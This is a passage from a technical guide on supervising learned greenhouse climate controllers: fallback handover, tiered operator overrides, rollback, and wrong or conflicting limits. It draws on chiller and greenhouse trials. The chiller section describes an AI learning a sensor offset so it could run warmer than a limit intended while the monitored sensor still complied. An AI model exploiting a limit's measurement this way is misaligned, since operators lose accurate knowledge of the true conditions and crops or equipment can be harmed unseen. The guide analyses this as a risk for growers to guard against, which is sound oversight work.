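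Some process computers also add up past temperature errors and increase the heating until the error disappears. If this rule runs in the background while the learned controller operates the equipment, the total can grow for days because the rule's output doesn't affect the temperature. At the handover, the rule would then turn the heating up fully even if the greenhouse didn't need it. Continually resetting the total so that the rule's output matches what the equipment is doing prevents this.

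Even a smooth handover takes time to settle. Luo and colleagues excluded two hours of data after each change of control so that the effects of one controller would not be counted towards the other. Greenhouse soil stores heat for longer than two hours, so a grower comparing the two modes should probably exclude at least a night of data after each change.

### Letting the learned controller return

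When the learned controller can resume control depends on why it was disconnected. After a short network failure, it can resume automatically. After a sensor fault, somebody should first compare the repaired sensor with an independent one. After a breached limit or a rejected set of actions, a person should first find the cause, since the same conditions would probably produce the same failure. If a person disconnected the controller, only a person should reconnect it, as in the chiller trials.

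An automatic return to the learned controller also needs a delay. Without one, the greenhouse could switch back and forth all night if the connection fails every half hour. The controller might have to send valid settings for 30 minutes, without the process computer applying them, before it takes over again. After two automatic returns in a day, a person should have to approve the third.

A controller may have out-of-date information when it restarts. *HearthNet* (2026), a control system for smart homes, marks a controller as unresponsive after two missed status messages. After restarting, the controller must load the current state and request a new permission before it sends commands, because the system rejects any command based on an old record or an expired permission.

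This matters particularly for RL. The network that Morcego and colleagues trained uses its own previous commands as an input. If the vents were at 60% when the network failed and the process computer has since closed them, the network must receive 0%, the actual opening. An MPC controller must likewise start its rate limits from the equipment's current position. The controller in the California office building estimates its starting conditions from the previous 24 hours' data, so a long gap in the records could delay its return.

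A grower should test the whole sequence before relying on it, for example by unplugging the network cable on a mild afternoon. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), a proposal for buildings, power grids and transport, recommends testing each fallback with simulations and drills before deployment. Drills also keep staff in practice. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

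### Losing the process computer or the power

The protections described so far depend on a working process computer. If it fails too, or if the power goes out, the greenhouse needs different protection.

| Failure | What still works | What has to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller or its connection | Process computer and all equipment | Fallback settings |
| Process computer | Equipment, often in its last position | Hardwired thermostat and storm interlock, then manual switches |
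| Mains power | Only devices with a battery or spring | Generator, with the process computer on a battery |

The watchdog on the process computer cannot detect the second or third failure, because it stops along with the computer. The alarm may stop as well. *Doberman* (2026), a control system for laboratory experiments, solves this with a remote machine in another building or institution. The control system regularly updates a file on that machine, which raises the alarm if the updates stop, so even a complete loss of power or network produces a warning.

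A greenhouse's remote watcher could phone the grower after five minutes without an update. If the grower then takes 30 minutes to arrive on a −5 °C night with the vents shut, 22 minutes remain to start the heating before the air cools to 5 °C. If the vents are stuck fully open, the air will fall below 5 °C before the grower arrives. A generator that starts by itself is therefore far safer than one that someone has to start, and it must be able to power the vent motors as well as the boiler and pumps.

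The lamps should stay off while the generator is running, because they could overload it. When mains power returns, the process computer should start on its fallback settings. Otherwise it might resume the learned controller's last commands, which could be several hours old.

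## Operator override and rollback

The automatic exits in the previous section respond to faults that a sensor or timer can detect. A grower may know things that no sensor reports, such as a fungus in one row or a crew about to start work. An override lets the grower act on that knowledge by giving a command that takes precedence over the learned controller. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* simulates a community centre whose heating schedule starts its night setback at 20:00, although older visitors stay until 22:00. In the simulation, staff told the system that people were still there, which removed two hours of discomfort and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours.

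An override changes what the equipment does now. If the learned controller keeps making poor decisions, the grower needs a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the controller.

### Four levels of override

A grower should override only what is needed to solve the problem, so that everything else keeps running normally. The times in the table are suggestions for the winter tomato house.

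| Override | Who may use it | Display | Expiry | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actuator, such as vents at 20% | Any trained worker on site | Orange mark beside the actuator, with a name and the time left | 2 hours | Old and new position, reason |
| One setpoint, such as the heating line | Grower on duty | Grower's value beside the controller's | 24 hours | Both values, reason, expected cost |
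| One compartment | Head grower | Banner on every screen for that compartment | 72 hours, then renewal | Reason, settings in use, result of review |
| Whole system | Anyone may switch it off, only the head grower may switch it on | Light on the control cabinet, message to all growers | None, but a daily reminder | Person, time, cause, who approved the return |

Only more senior people can set longer overrides. The proposal for urban systems follows the same rule, letting a duty engineer pause an algorithm for four hours, a city official for 72 hours and a civic board for 30 days. The whole-system override does not expire, because a controller that someone has deliberately switched off should not restart by itself.

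The other overrides should end while someone is there to watch. The process computer can warn the grower half an hour before an override expires, then move the setting back gradually. If an override would expire at night, the computer should prompt staff before they leave to cancel it or extend it until morning.

A software override does not protect a worker who is repairing a vent motor, because it can expire or another command can replace it. The worker must switch off the motor's power and lock the switch.

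CISA recommends logging an AI system under its own identity, separate from any person or other machine. In a greenhouse, the log should also distinguish the learned controller from the safety filter and the process computer, so that operators can tell afterwards which of them opened the vents.

### Keeping interlocks above overrides

No override should disable an interlock. BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, already provides a standard way to rank commands. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* describes 16 slots for each controllable value, and the equipment follows the filled slot with the lowest number. Slots 1 and 2 are for life safety, slot 5 is for critical equipment, and slot 8 is for a manual operator. Clearing a slot releases its command. If all the slots are empty, a stored default applies.

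Beckhoff's building controllers by default put the safety of people in priority slot 1 and the safety of plant equipment in slot 3. A manual command given at the equipment goes in slot 7, a remote manual command in slot 8 and the ordinary program in slot 15. The table shows how this order works for a greenhouse vent before, during and after a storm.

| Slot | Source | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
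| 3 | Storm rule | Empty | 0% | Empty |
| 8 | Grower, by remote connection | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 15 | Learned controller | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| | Actual vent opening | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The storm rule rightly takes priority, but the vents reopen to 20% when the wind drops, perhaps at three in the morning. Commands given during the emergency can also take effect later, as in Siemens' *Lighting Control*, where manual switching during an active safety function takes effect only once that function ends. In a greenhouse, it is safer for the storm rule to cancel every vent override, so that a grower who still wants the vents open has to enter the command again.

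The ranking also depends on who can write to each slot. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* says that users can command or release any slot their privileges allow. An ordinary grower's login should therefore reach slots 7 and 8 but none with higher priority. Many greenhouse process computers don't use BACnet, so a grower should ask the supplier for the equivalent order of precedence.

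Operators cannot override a hardwired interlock through the control software, whatever their login. If a faulty wind sensor keeps the vents shut on a hot day, the remedy is to replace the sensor, which costs much less than replacing a roof damaged by wind.

### Forgotten overrides

Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016), in *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, interviewed ten people who operate heating and cooling across more than 870 American buildings. Operators often overrode a setting to make a repair and then forgot to release it. One consultant called this extremely common and said these overrides could last "weeks or years". The building systems kept only a limited history of past commands and had no field for explaining an override.

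Overrides left in place can waste energy, though it is uncertain how much. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on System Efficiency* reports that energy consumption on a large campus fell by 8 to 25%, depending on the building, after a power cut reset the controls. The company attributes this to the reset clearing old overrides. It had optimised the system itself, and a reset can change other things, so the figures are probably an upper estimate. Building Design+Construction's *Top 5 building HVAC system problems and how to fix them* describes a school where forgotten overrides kept the cooling running in midsummer as if the building were full.

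Suppose a grower sets a minimum vent opening of 10% on a damp morning and forgets it for a month. In the lettuce model, the extra ventilation removes 10.6 W/m² of heat when it is 16 °C inside and 5 °C outside. Replacing that heat over thirty 13-hour nights would cost about €5,300 per hectare at the prices Liu and colleagues use. The crop looks healthy and the temperature is normal, so nothing prompts the grower to look for the cause of the extra heating.

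The simplest remedy is an expiry time. Fowler (2014), writing for an energy consultancy, suggests a physical button for overrides that expire after a period such as 24 hours, along with alerts for equipment that is not in automatic mode. He warns against preventing overrides altogether. Buildings' *The After-Hours HVAC Blind Spot* reports that one building's after-hours electricity use for heating and cooling fell by 48% after it replaced anonymous after-hours overrides with named, time-limited bookings. Because there was no comparison, it is unclear how much of that fall came from the bookings.

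Marking overrides on the screen and showing their cost also help. On the screens described in *Controlling BACnet priority levels*, an icon turns orange when a value has a priority of 8 or higher. An energy manager interviewed by Balaji and colleagues wanted the system to show the yearly cost as soon as an operator set an override. For the forgotten vent opening, the message would be "about €14 per hectare per hour".

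### When the controller works against the grower

An override of one actuator can fail because the learned controller compensates through another. Suppose the lettuce house is at 18 °C on a sunless day, with 0 °C outside, and the grower opens the vents to 20% to cool the air before a crew starts work. If the heating stayed at 110 W/m², the house would settle at 13.7 °C. But the controller still targets 18 °C, so it raises the heating to 145 W/m² and the temperature hardly changes. The extra heat costs about €45 per hectare per hour.

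If the grower had opened the vents to dry the air, the same response would have been correct. The override screen should therefore have the grower choose whether to hold the temperature or let it change. If the grower lets it change, the controller must not add heat until the override ends or the air reaches a limit.

The lighting mismatch at Great Lakes Greenhouses was a milder version of this problem. During a 2022 trial with organic eggplants, the software planned around its own lamp schedule instead of the staff's settings until Koidra made it detect them. Tran explains that staff controlled the lamps because the lighting was new and the power generator and its schedule still had to be stabilised. The software was then an expert system, with rules based on experienced growers' practice.

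A wrong lighting schedule can considerably upset a controller's plan. The lamps in a later trial at Great Lakes gave 80 micromoles of light per square metre per second, which takes roughly 30 W/m² of electricity with efficient LEDs. Nearly all of that becomes heat, enough to raise the temperature in a closed lettuce house by about 5 °C. If the plan assumes the lamps are on when they are off, the heating pipes must supply roughly 30 W/m² more than planned. The controller may also dose CO2 for photosynthesis that isn't happening.

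By Koidra's own account, the AI-controlled eggplants still yielded 28.5% more than those in the grower-run zone. The trial did not measure how much the mismatch hurt the results, because every result reflected the combined work of the software and the staff.

To detect an override, the controller should compare the actual position of each actuator with its own last command. If they differ in two readings in a row, it should treat the actual position as fixed and plan the other settings around it. For lamps, the controller also needs to read the grower's schedule or the override's expiry time, because a plan for the next six hours has to include when they will switch off.

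Undetected overrides also distort what the controller learns. With the vents at 20%, the lettuce house loses 8.0 W/m² per degree instead of 6.1. A model that refits itself every night and assumes the vents are shut would overestimate the building's heat loss with the vents shut by about a third.

### Too many overrides, or too few

Suppose a cautious grower takes over on the 15 coldest of 120 winter nights. The learned controller then runs the greenhouse on 87.5% of nights, but never in a hard frost. The record should therefore show the weather during overrides as well as their number. To test the controller in colder weather, the grower can let it run on a moderately cold night, then on colder ones, with staff present and the fallback ready.

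Frequent overrides may share a cause. If growers change the same setting in the same conditions three times in a week, the controller's model or one of its soft limits probably needs correcting.

Growers who never intervene may miss faults. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, a fault can escalate before operators become aware of it. False alarms increase this risk by distracting operators and adding to their workload. If software checks the greenhouse every five minutes and 1% of checks raise a false alarm, growers get about 86 false alarms a month. With one real fault a month, only one alarm in 87 is genuine, and most people would stop checking them. One operator showed Balaji and colleagues a backlog of more than 100,000 alerts.

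The system can raise fewer alarms by requiring several bad readings before each one and by grouping alarms with the same cause. A reasonable target for a greenhouse is few enough alarms that someone can investigate every one.

Growers also need practice. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. In a greenhouse, this can mean carrying a separate thermometer on the morning round and checking that the vent positions match those on the screen. Running one compartment by hand for a day each month could help growers maintain their skills, but the monthly interval is a guess because CISA's guidance includes no measurements of how quickly skills fade.

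### Explanations that help a grower decide

A grower can judge a plan better if the software explains it. In *Automated analysis and textual summarization of time-varying references*, Naagarajan, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2025) turned the daily setpoint plans of an MPC controller into text. The plans gave temperature, CO2 and humidity every five minutes for a simulated tomato greenhouse with Berlin weather from 2011. An algorithm found when each curve changed direction, and a template described each stretch between those times in a sentence. GPT-4 then condensed the sentences into a paragraph.

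For 50 plans, the summaries scored 0.82 against the longer text on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely two texts agree in meaning. The score does not measure whether a grower would make a better decision, and no growers tested the system.

The published sample summaries have obvious faults. In one, humidity starts at 89%, stays around "89% to 89%" and ends with an increase to 89%, presumably because rounding removed the differences. The template calls a CO2 fall of 4 ppm over more than three hours a "sharp decrease". In another summary, a planned humidity drop from 89% to 60% within two hours appears in the middle of a paragraph of minor changes, although a grower would want to read it first.

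The summaries also describe what the controller plans without explaining why. A grower deciding whether to override needs to know the reason and the cost of the alternative. MPC can provide both. The software can report which limit the plan is close to, then run the optimisation again with the grower's preferred setting fixed and compare the two results. An invented message for the tomato house might read:

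*From 04:00 to 08:00 the heating line rises by 2 °C to keep the fruit dry at sunrise. Leaving it unchanged would save about €65 per hectare, but the fruit would probably be wet for two hours.*

A language model can write such a message, but the numbers in it should come from the optimiser. An RL network has no explicit plan to inspect, but the software can simulate the network's command and the grower's alternative in a model of the greenhouse. This predicts the consequences of each choice but doesn't explain why the network chose its command.

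### Overrides as training data

Every override records a disagreement between a grower and the controller, so overrides could be used to train the next version. Xiao and colleagues tested three ways of using growers' input while an RL controller trained in the simulated lettuce house. The input came from a program that imitated a grower and was deliberately imperfect. It maximized growth at that moment without accounting for the cost of heat and CO2.

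**Policy shaping** combines the controller's preferences with the grower's advice. Suppose the controller would lower the temperature setpoint with probability 0.5, keep it with 0.3 and raise it with 0.2, and the grower's advice gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Multiplying each pair and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 0.20, 0.24 and 0.56, so the controller will now probably raise it. **Control sharing** sometimes replaces the controller's action with the one that a second network, trained on the grower's feedback, rates best. **Reward shaping** leaves the choice of action alone and adds the feedback to the reward:

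new reward = profit − penalty + β × feedback

In one method, β is the weight of the feedback, and in the other two it is the probability of using the grower's input at a given step. In all three, β fell to zero over the first 400,000 of 500,000 training steps, so the finished controller ran without the grower's input.

| Method | Best average result (guilders/m²) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 1.91 | |
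| Policy shaping with precise advice | 2.07 | +8.4% |
| Control sharing | 2.04 | +6.8% |
| Reward shaping | 1.73 | −9.4% |

The results are profit minus the penalty for breached limits, averaged over 15 training runs and seven 56-day test crops. Xiao and colleagues tried four starting values of β and compared the best result for each method on those same test crops, so the two gains are probably somewhat overstated. With the highest starting value, 0.5, control sharing did slightly worse than standard RL.

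Reward shaping did badly because it changed the goal. A controller trained on the feedback alone scored only 0.71. With the other two methods, the grower's input only influenced which actions the controller tried, and the controller still learned which ones to repeat based on profit. A grower's overrides should likewise be used as suggestions to test in a simulator. Treating each override as a penalty would teach the controller to avoid disagreeing with the grower, even when the grower was wrong.

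When fewer inputs were available, a network could still learn to predict advice about actions fairly well, but its predictions of good-or-bad feedback became much worse. The override screen should therefore record the setting the grower wanted, which is more useful than a complaint about the controller's choice.

The override log should also record the grower's reason. A grower might lower the temperature because of a visiting school class, a broken screen motor or a disagreement with the plan, and only the disagreement is advice about ordinary control. Real overrides also come mostly from unusual days, while the simulated grower could give advice at any step. A controller trained only on overrides would therefore learn little about ordinary days when the grower was satisfied.

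### What a rollback has to restore

An update may make a controller worse. CISA advises operators to maintain a known good state and to know when to restore a system from backup. A backup of a learned controller needs several parts that match each other.

| Part | What can go wrong if it doesn't match the rest |
|---|---|
| Control policy or optimiser | It expects inputs in another order or unit |
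| Greenhouse model | It predicts the effect of a screen that staff have since replaced |
| Permitted ranges and soft limits | The policy requests settings that the new ranges block |
| Sensor calibration | The model expects readings with an old error |
| Connection software | It sends minutes where the process computer expects seconds |

Calibration is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose a model was trained on readings from a thermometer that read 1 °C too high, and staff have since corrected it. On a night of −5 °C, the old model calculates that 122 W/m² will hold the lettuce house at 16 °C, but the house settles at 15 °C. Regular measurements let MPC correct part of this error, but it still overestimates how warm the house will be.

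After a rollback, the process computer must keep using the corrected temperature reading, because its frost rule would otherwise act 1 °C too late. The restored controller can receive a copy of the reading with the old error added back until somebody refits its model. Hard limits must also keep their current values. For example, if the builder has lowered the storm trigger since the backup, the rollback must not raise it again.

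Rolling back to a saved version of the controller should not restore old measurements. A controller that estimates crop weight, for example, needs the current estimate because the plants have grown since the backup.

A controller version counts as tested once it has run the grower's own greenhouse for, say, two weeks in similar weather. The grower should keep one tested version for winter and one for summer, with copies on site in case the vendor's server is unavailable. Staff should practise restoring a saved version once a season.

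The grower and vendor should agree on the triggers before each update. For the first two weeks, reasonable ones would be:

- the process computer has to take control away from the new version because of a breached limit
- heat use is 15% above what the earlier version would have used in the same weather, three nights in a row
- the safety filter corrects twice as many commands as before
- growers override the same setting on three consecutive days.

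Rollback does not help if the cause is a stuck thermometer or a weak boiler, because the fault would remain under the earlier version. If the problem continues under the fallback settings, the new version is probably not the cause.

### A rollback on a cold night

This example uses the heat balance of the lettuce house, with the vents shut and −5 °C outside, but the crop is tomatoes with a night minimum of 16 °C. It ignores heat stored in the pipes. A faulty update, version 42, lowers the heating line to 10 °C, which is within its permitted range.

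| Time | Controller | Air | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:00 | Staff save version 41 and install version 42 | 18 °C | Healthy |
| 22:00 | Version 42 lowers the heating line to 10 °C | 16 °C | Healthy |
| 22:08 | The air falls more than 2 °C below the minimum | 14 °C | Cooling |
| 22:38 | After 30 minutes, the fallback takes over with full heating and alerts the grower | 8.6 °C | Cold |
| 23:10 | The grower finds the cause in the log and restores version 41, without giving it control | 12.1 °C | Fruit may be colder than the air and wet |
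| Midnight | The fallback remains in control | 15.5 °C | Fruit still warming |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The grower checks the crop and lets version 41 take over | 18 °C | No visible damage yet |
| Next two weeks | Version 41 runs normally | Normal | Staff look for fungal disease |
| 40 to 60 days later | Version 41 runs normally | Normal | Fruit may be missing if the cold damaged flowers |

The fallback alone warms the air back to near its minimum within two hours of the mistake. Restoring version 41 only makes it safe to use a learned controller again the next day. The rule from an earlier section that keeps the heating line within 4 °C of the grower's setting would have limited the damage, because the air would have settled at about 12.8 °C.

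The crop has still spent almost an hour and a half below 14 °C, and rapid reheating may have left the fruit wet. The rollback should therefore create a list of crop checks, with dates, that stays open after the controller is working again. Version 41 has no record of what happened to the plants that night, so the grower also has to decide whether to run the house warmer for a few days to make up for lost growth.

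## When the limits themselves are wrong

If growers keep overriding the same setting in the same weather, the problem may be a limit rather than the controller. The safety filter, the process computer and the fallback mode all enforce whatever limits people give them, and a rollback leaves the hard limits unchanged. Somebody has to work out what is wrong with the limit before changing it, because loosening a limit that only looks too tight can be worse than leaving it alone.

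### Seven kinds of error

| Error | Greenhouse example | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too tight | Ice rule keeps the vents shut below 10 °C outside instead of 4 °C | The old rules or the grower often do what the controller may not | Compare with past operation, then loosen |
| Too loose | Heating line may fall to 0 °C | Controller stays at the limit and the crop suffers without an alarm | Tighten to a value the crop can survive |
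| Missing | No minimum amount of water per day | Crop suffers while every reading is within its limits | Add the limit |
| In conflict | Light rule, humidity cap and night temperature cap, with the lamps on | No permitted action in some weather | Find the smallest set that conflicts, then apply a priority order |
| Wrong variable | Cap on relative humidity, meant to keep leaves dry | Wet leaves without a breach, or breaches with dry leaves | Limit the gap between leaf temperature and dew point |
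| Wrong time span | Minimum for the 24-hour average temperature only | Normal averages, but cold damage | Add a limit for the shorter span |
| Out of date | Minimum vent opening still capped at the value for seedlings | Breaches or overrides increase from week to week | Tie the limit to the crop's stage and set a review date |

Loose and missing limits are the hardest to notice because they never trigger an alarm. Van Laatum and colleagues warn that extreme humidity can look profitable if the model leaves out the resulting damage. Plotting how many hours the greenhouse spends at each temperature, humidity and CO2 level can reveal these gaps. If many of the hours fall at a value nobody chose, such as 95% humidity every night, the controller has probably found a saving that no limit prevents.

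A limit can fail completely if it uses different units from the sensor. Luo and colleagues found such mismatches in the chiller trials by DeepMind and Trane. In a greenhouse, a humidity cap of 85 never triggers if the sensor reports 93% as 0.93, and a cap of 0.85 always triggers if the sensor reports it as 93.

A minimum set only on the 24-hour average temperature can allow a dangerously cold night. A minimum of 16 °C, for example, would allow fourteen hours at 22 °C and ten hours at 7.6 °C, which average exactly 16 °C. Tomato growers do manage the daily average, but a limit on it needs to be paired with a separate minimum for each hour.

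Limits go out of date as the crop grows. In the lettuce model, the crop's evaporation in a given climate is proportional to 1 − e^(−53w), where w is its dry weight in kilograms per square metre. As the crop grows from 3.5 to 50 grams per square metre, evaporation increases about five and a half times. A cap of 10% on the minimum vent opening could therefore suit young plants but be far too low a few weeks later.

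### How the chiller trials corrected their limits

The most detailed account of wrong limits comes from building cooling. Before the live experiments, Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to list the limits the learned controller had to respect. They listed 59 limits on actions, such as a chiller's temperature setpoint, and 24 on observations, such as the temperature of the water the chiller supplied. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to state all their limits in advance in a form that software could check.

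Some of the limits were complicated. One had this form:

t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁) / (h₂ − l₂) × (o − l₂))))

Here t is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either measurements or values that the managers chose and could change. If h₁ is lower than l₁, the formula describes a sloping limit. For example, with invented values of l₁ = 50, h₁ = 44, l₂ = 60, h₂ = 80 and h₃ = 52, the limit on t is 50 when o is 70 and 47 when o is 80. If a manager later raises h₁ to 51, the slope disappears and the limit becomes 52 for every value of o. The software would report no error, because the formula is still valid.

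The limits also sometimes conflicted, so that no candidate action satisfied all of them, and control went back to the plant's existing rules. The researchers narrowed down which limits were responsible, then worked with Trane to decide which were necessary.

Regular comparisons between the AI's choices and the old controller's revealed other limits that were too tight. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that the AI would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Trane and the researchers then relaxed those limits.

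This comparison works because the old rules had already run the plant, so an action they took regularly was unlikely to be dangerous. It isn't proof, since the old rules could have been causing slow damage or relying on an operator to step in. The old rules also breached some of the observation limits during the trials. Averaged over one experiment, the two controllers kept most limits about equally often, and Luo and colleagues attribute some of the breaches by both to limits that were too tight. A grower can use the same comparison to diagnose a problem:

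| Learned controller | Old rules in similar weather | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches the limit | Keep it | The controller or its model |
| Breaches the limit | Breach it too, without harm | Limit too tight |
| Breaches the limit | Breach it too, with harm | Equipment too weak, or poor rules |
| May not take an action | Take it regularly, without harm | Limit on that action too tight |

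In the trials, the two controllers ran on alternate days and therefore in similar weather, which made their results easier to compare. A grower without a second compartment has to compare results with records from an earlier season, when the crop may have been at a different stage.

Some limits also covered longer periods than the AI's model could predict. A new water flow takes effect within about five minutes, but chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, and their running hours had to balance over several weeks. The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so it could not be used to judge whether one chiller fewer would be enough for the next two hours. The researchers used fixed rules to set the number of running chillers and left their running order out of the experiment. In a greenhouse, a controller that plans six hours ahead can keep to a boiler's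 minimum rest time, but a separate system has to track leaf wetness over a week.

It is unclear how much the revised limits contributed to the energy savings. The researchers say the experiments were too short and conditions too variable to measure the effect of any single change. They describe the revisions as time-consuming but necessary.

### Two sensors that disagreed by 2 °F

In the same trials, the AI at times set a chiller to 47 °F (8.3 °C) although the water had an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). The limit applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, but the chiller followed a sensor at its own outlet, which read 2 °F higher. A setpoint of 45 °F therefore cooled the water in the main pipe to 43 °F, which was colder than necessary. The AI learned this difference from the data and raised the setpoint to compensate.

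Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement. The limit was on the main sensor, which read exactly 45 °F, and 47 °F was within the permitted range for the setpoint. The managers also tolerated small breaches of the observation limits, and water that is slightly too warm does little lasting harm. But the argument depends on the main sensor being right, and when two sensors disagree, their readings alone can't show which is correct.

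| What is wrong | Chiller sensor | Main sensor | True temperature | Limit of 45 °F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2 °F high | 47 °F | 45 °F | 45 °F | Kept |
| Main sensor reads 2 °F low | 47 °F | 45 °F | 47 °F | Breached, but the display looks normal |
| Each sensor is wrong by 1 °F | 47 °F | 45 °F | 46 °F | Breached, but the display looks normal |
| Nothing, after recalibration of the chiller sensor | 47 °F | 47 °F | 47 °F | Breached until the AI adapts |

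The last row matters because someone recalibrated the chiller sensors at one site, and their readings jumped. A correct repair like this could cause a controller that has learned to add 2 °F to breach the limit. The AI retrained every day on all the data so far, but one day adds only about 300 examples to a month's roughly 10,000, so it might not unlearn the old difference immediately.

A greenhouse can have the same problem. Suppose the heating follows one thermometer, and the night minimum of 16 °C applies to a second one that reads 1 °C higher. A learned controller could learn to lower the heating line by 1 °C and still satisfy the limit, which saves about €8 per hectare per hour in the lettuce house with the vents shut. The saving is real if the second thermometer is accurate, but if it reads 1 °C too high, the crop spends every night at 15 °C while the display shows 16 °C.

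With a minimum of 16 °C, a grower who keeps the greenhouse at 17 °C has a one-degree margin, but a controller that holds the measured temperature at exactly 16 °C has none, so if the sensor reads high, the true temperature is below the limit by the full sensor error.

A learned correction to a limit's sensor is acceptable if somebody has recently checked that sensor against an independent one and a breach would do little harm before the next check. A frost trigger fails the second condition, so the process computer should ignore any learned correction when it checks the hard limits.

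The chiller plant also provides a simple way to detect sensor drift. When only one chiller was running, the temperatures at its outlet and in the main pipe should have been nearly the same, so the researchers could check the sensors by plotting one reading against the other. In a greenhouse, thermometers at the same height should nearly agree on a still night with the lamps off and the fans mixing the air. If they disagree, one of them has drifted, and a calibrated hand-held thermometer can show which.

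### A humidity sensor that reads five points low

For wet leaves, an error that looks small on the display can use up most of the safety margin. The dew point follows from air temperature T and relative humidity RH by a standard approximation, the Magnus formula:

g = ln(RH / 100) + 17.62 × T / (243.12 + T)

dew point = 243.12 × g / (17.62 − g)

At 18 °C and 85% humidity, g is 1.052 and the dew point is 15.4 °C. If the sensor reads five percentage points low, the true humidity is 90%, g is 1.109 and the dew point is 16.3 °C.

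| | According to the display | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Relative humidity | 85% | 90% |
| Dew point | 15.4 °C | 16.3 °C |
| How much colder than the air a leaf can be before it gets wet | 2.6 °C | 1.7 °C |
| A leaf at 16 °C | Dry, by 0.6 °C | Wet |

Replacing the humidity cap with a limit on the dew point corrects the choice of variable but not the sensor error, because the software still calculates the dew point from the same humidity reading. If the controller must keep the coldest leaf 1 °C above the dew point, this error reduces the real margin to 0.1 °C. If the infrared thermometer also reads half a degree too high, the leaf could fall below the dew point without the controller detecting it.

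The grower could widen the margin to 2 °C. If the coldest leaf is 1.5 °C colder than the air, the displayed humidity at 18 °C would then have to stay at or below 80%. If the crop gives off 20 grams of water per square metre per hour and the outdoor air is at 5 °C and 90% humidity, lowering the humidity from 85% to 80% takes about 12% more ventilation, and replacing the extra heat lost costs roughly €2 per hectare per hour. That is affordable for a few weeks, but correcting the sensor is cheaper. Wet table salt in a sealed container holds the air at about 75% humidity, so a sensor that settles at 70% there reads five points low.

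### Three temperature ranges for one lettuce house

Even a limit with an accurate sensor can have a debatable value. Three studies used van Henten's lettuce model with quite different limits:

| Study | Temperature | CO2 | Highest humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 6.5 to 40 °C | Up to 1,500 ppm | 90% |
| Panagopoulos and colleagues | 10 to 25 °C | 400 to 1,600 ppm | 80% |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 to 20 °C | 500 to 1,600 ppm | 80% |

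Xiao and colleagues took their limits from van Henten's original 1994 work. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe theirs as standard practice, while Liu and colleagues call theirs a range suitable for the crop. Other studies of the same greenhouse used different limits. Morcego and colleagues set separate ranges for day and night, and Mallick and colleagues capped humidity at 70%.

As a result, the same climate can be safe in one study and a breach in another:

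| Condition | Xiao | Panagopoulos | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C at night | Allowed | Breach | Breach |
| 24 °C in the afternoon | Allowed | Allowed | Breach |
| 85% humidity | Allowed | Breach | Breach |
| 450 ppm of CO2 | Allowed | Allowed | Breach |
| 1,550 ppm of CO2 | Breach | Allowed | Allowed |

Four hours at 24 °C would add 0.16 to the violation total that Liu and colleagues use, almost a quarter of their budget for the entire crop. The same four hours would add nothing under the other two sets of limits. On one warm day in the simulation by Panagopoulos and colleagues, the controller had to ventilate to keep the air below 25 °C. It met that limit, but the temperature would have been well over the 20 °C limit that Liu and colleagues use.

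A statement that a controller "had no violations" therefore means little unless the limits are given, and the same is true of percentages. Liu and colleagues report an 18.65% cut in violations, measured against their own limits and with their own weights for each kind of breach. With a range of 6.5 to 40 °C, both of their controllers might have had no temperature breaches. Profits are also hard to compare, because a wider range gives the optimiser more ways to earn money.

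This evidence does not show that any of the three ranges is correct, because the model does not simulate disease, frost damage or poor quality. Liu and colleagues say that fewer hours of high humidity may reduce the risk of disease, but acknowledge that they did not model it. A grower should ask a vendor for hourly temperatures, humidity and CO2 levels instead of a violation score, then count the breaches of the limits for their own crop and cultivar.

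### Lamps, screens and the Dutch light rule

Limits can each be reasonable and still conflict. The Besluit activiteiten leefomgeving, a national decree in force since 2024, requires Dutch growers to close light-blocking screens while the lamps are on, because lit greenhouses brighten the night sky. If the lamps give less than 15,000 lux, the screens must block at least 74% of the light in the late night, according to AAB Nederland's *Maatwerk lichthinder Abraham Kroesweg 28-44 Waddinxveen* (2024), a consultant's report for a rose grower. ODMH's *Vraag en antwoord belichting Glastuinbouwbedrijf*, a regional regulator's guide that still refers to the previous decree, gives 98% for brighter lamps in the late night, and 98% for every greenhouse in the dark period before the late night.

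| Months | Dark period | Late night |
|---|---|---|
| November to March | 18:00 to midnight | Midnight to sunrise |
| September, October and April | Half an hour after sunset to 02:00 | 02:00 to sunrise |

A fixed lamp schedule can stop fitting the limits when the hours change. The standard rules in the tomato simulator of van Laatum and colleagues turn the lamps on at midnight. This fits the Dutch late night in winter, but in April the lamps would be on for two hours of the dark period, when the screen has to block 98% of the light.

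A closed screen also traps heat and moisture. Take the winter tomato house on a mild February night, at 12 °C and 90% humidity outside, with lamps that draw 100 W/m² and give just under 15,000 lux. The grower wants the air at no more than 20 °C and 85% humidity. The estimate below assumes that:

- a fully closed screen cuts heat loss through the roof by 40%
- the highest possible ventilation falls from 7.5 mm/s to zero in proportion as the screen closes
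- the crop gives off 50 grams of water per square metre per hour with the lamps at full power and 20 with them off, which takes up some of the heat.

With a screen that blocks 99% of the light, holding back 74% means closing it about 75% of the way.

| Choice | Air | Humidity | Light held back | Heating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lamps, screen 75% closed | 21.9 °C | 88% | 74% | None | Too warm and too humid |
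| Full lamps, screen 60% closed | 19.8 °C | 84% | 59% | None | Breaks the light rule |
| Full lamps, screen 75% closed, warmer air | 22.6 °C | 85% | 74% | 5 W/m² | Too warm |
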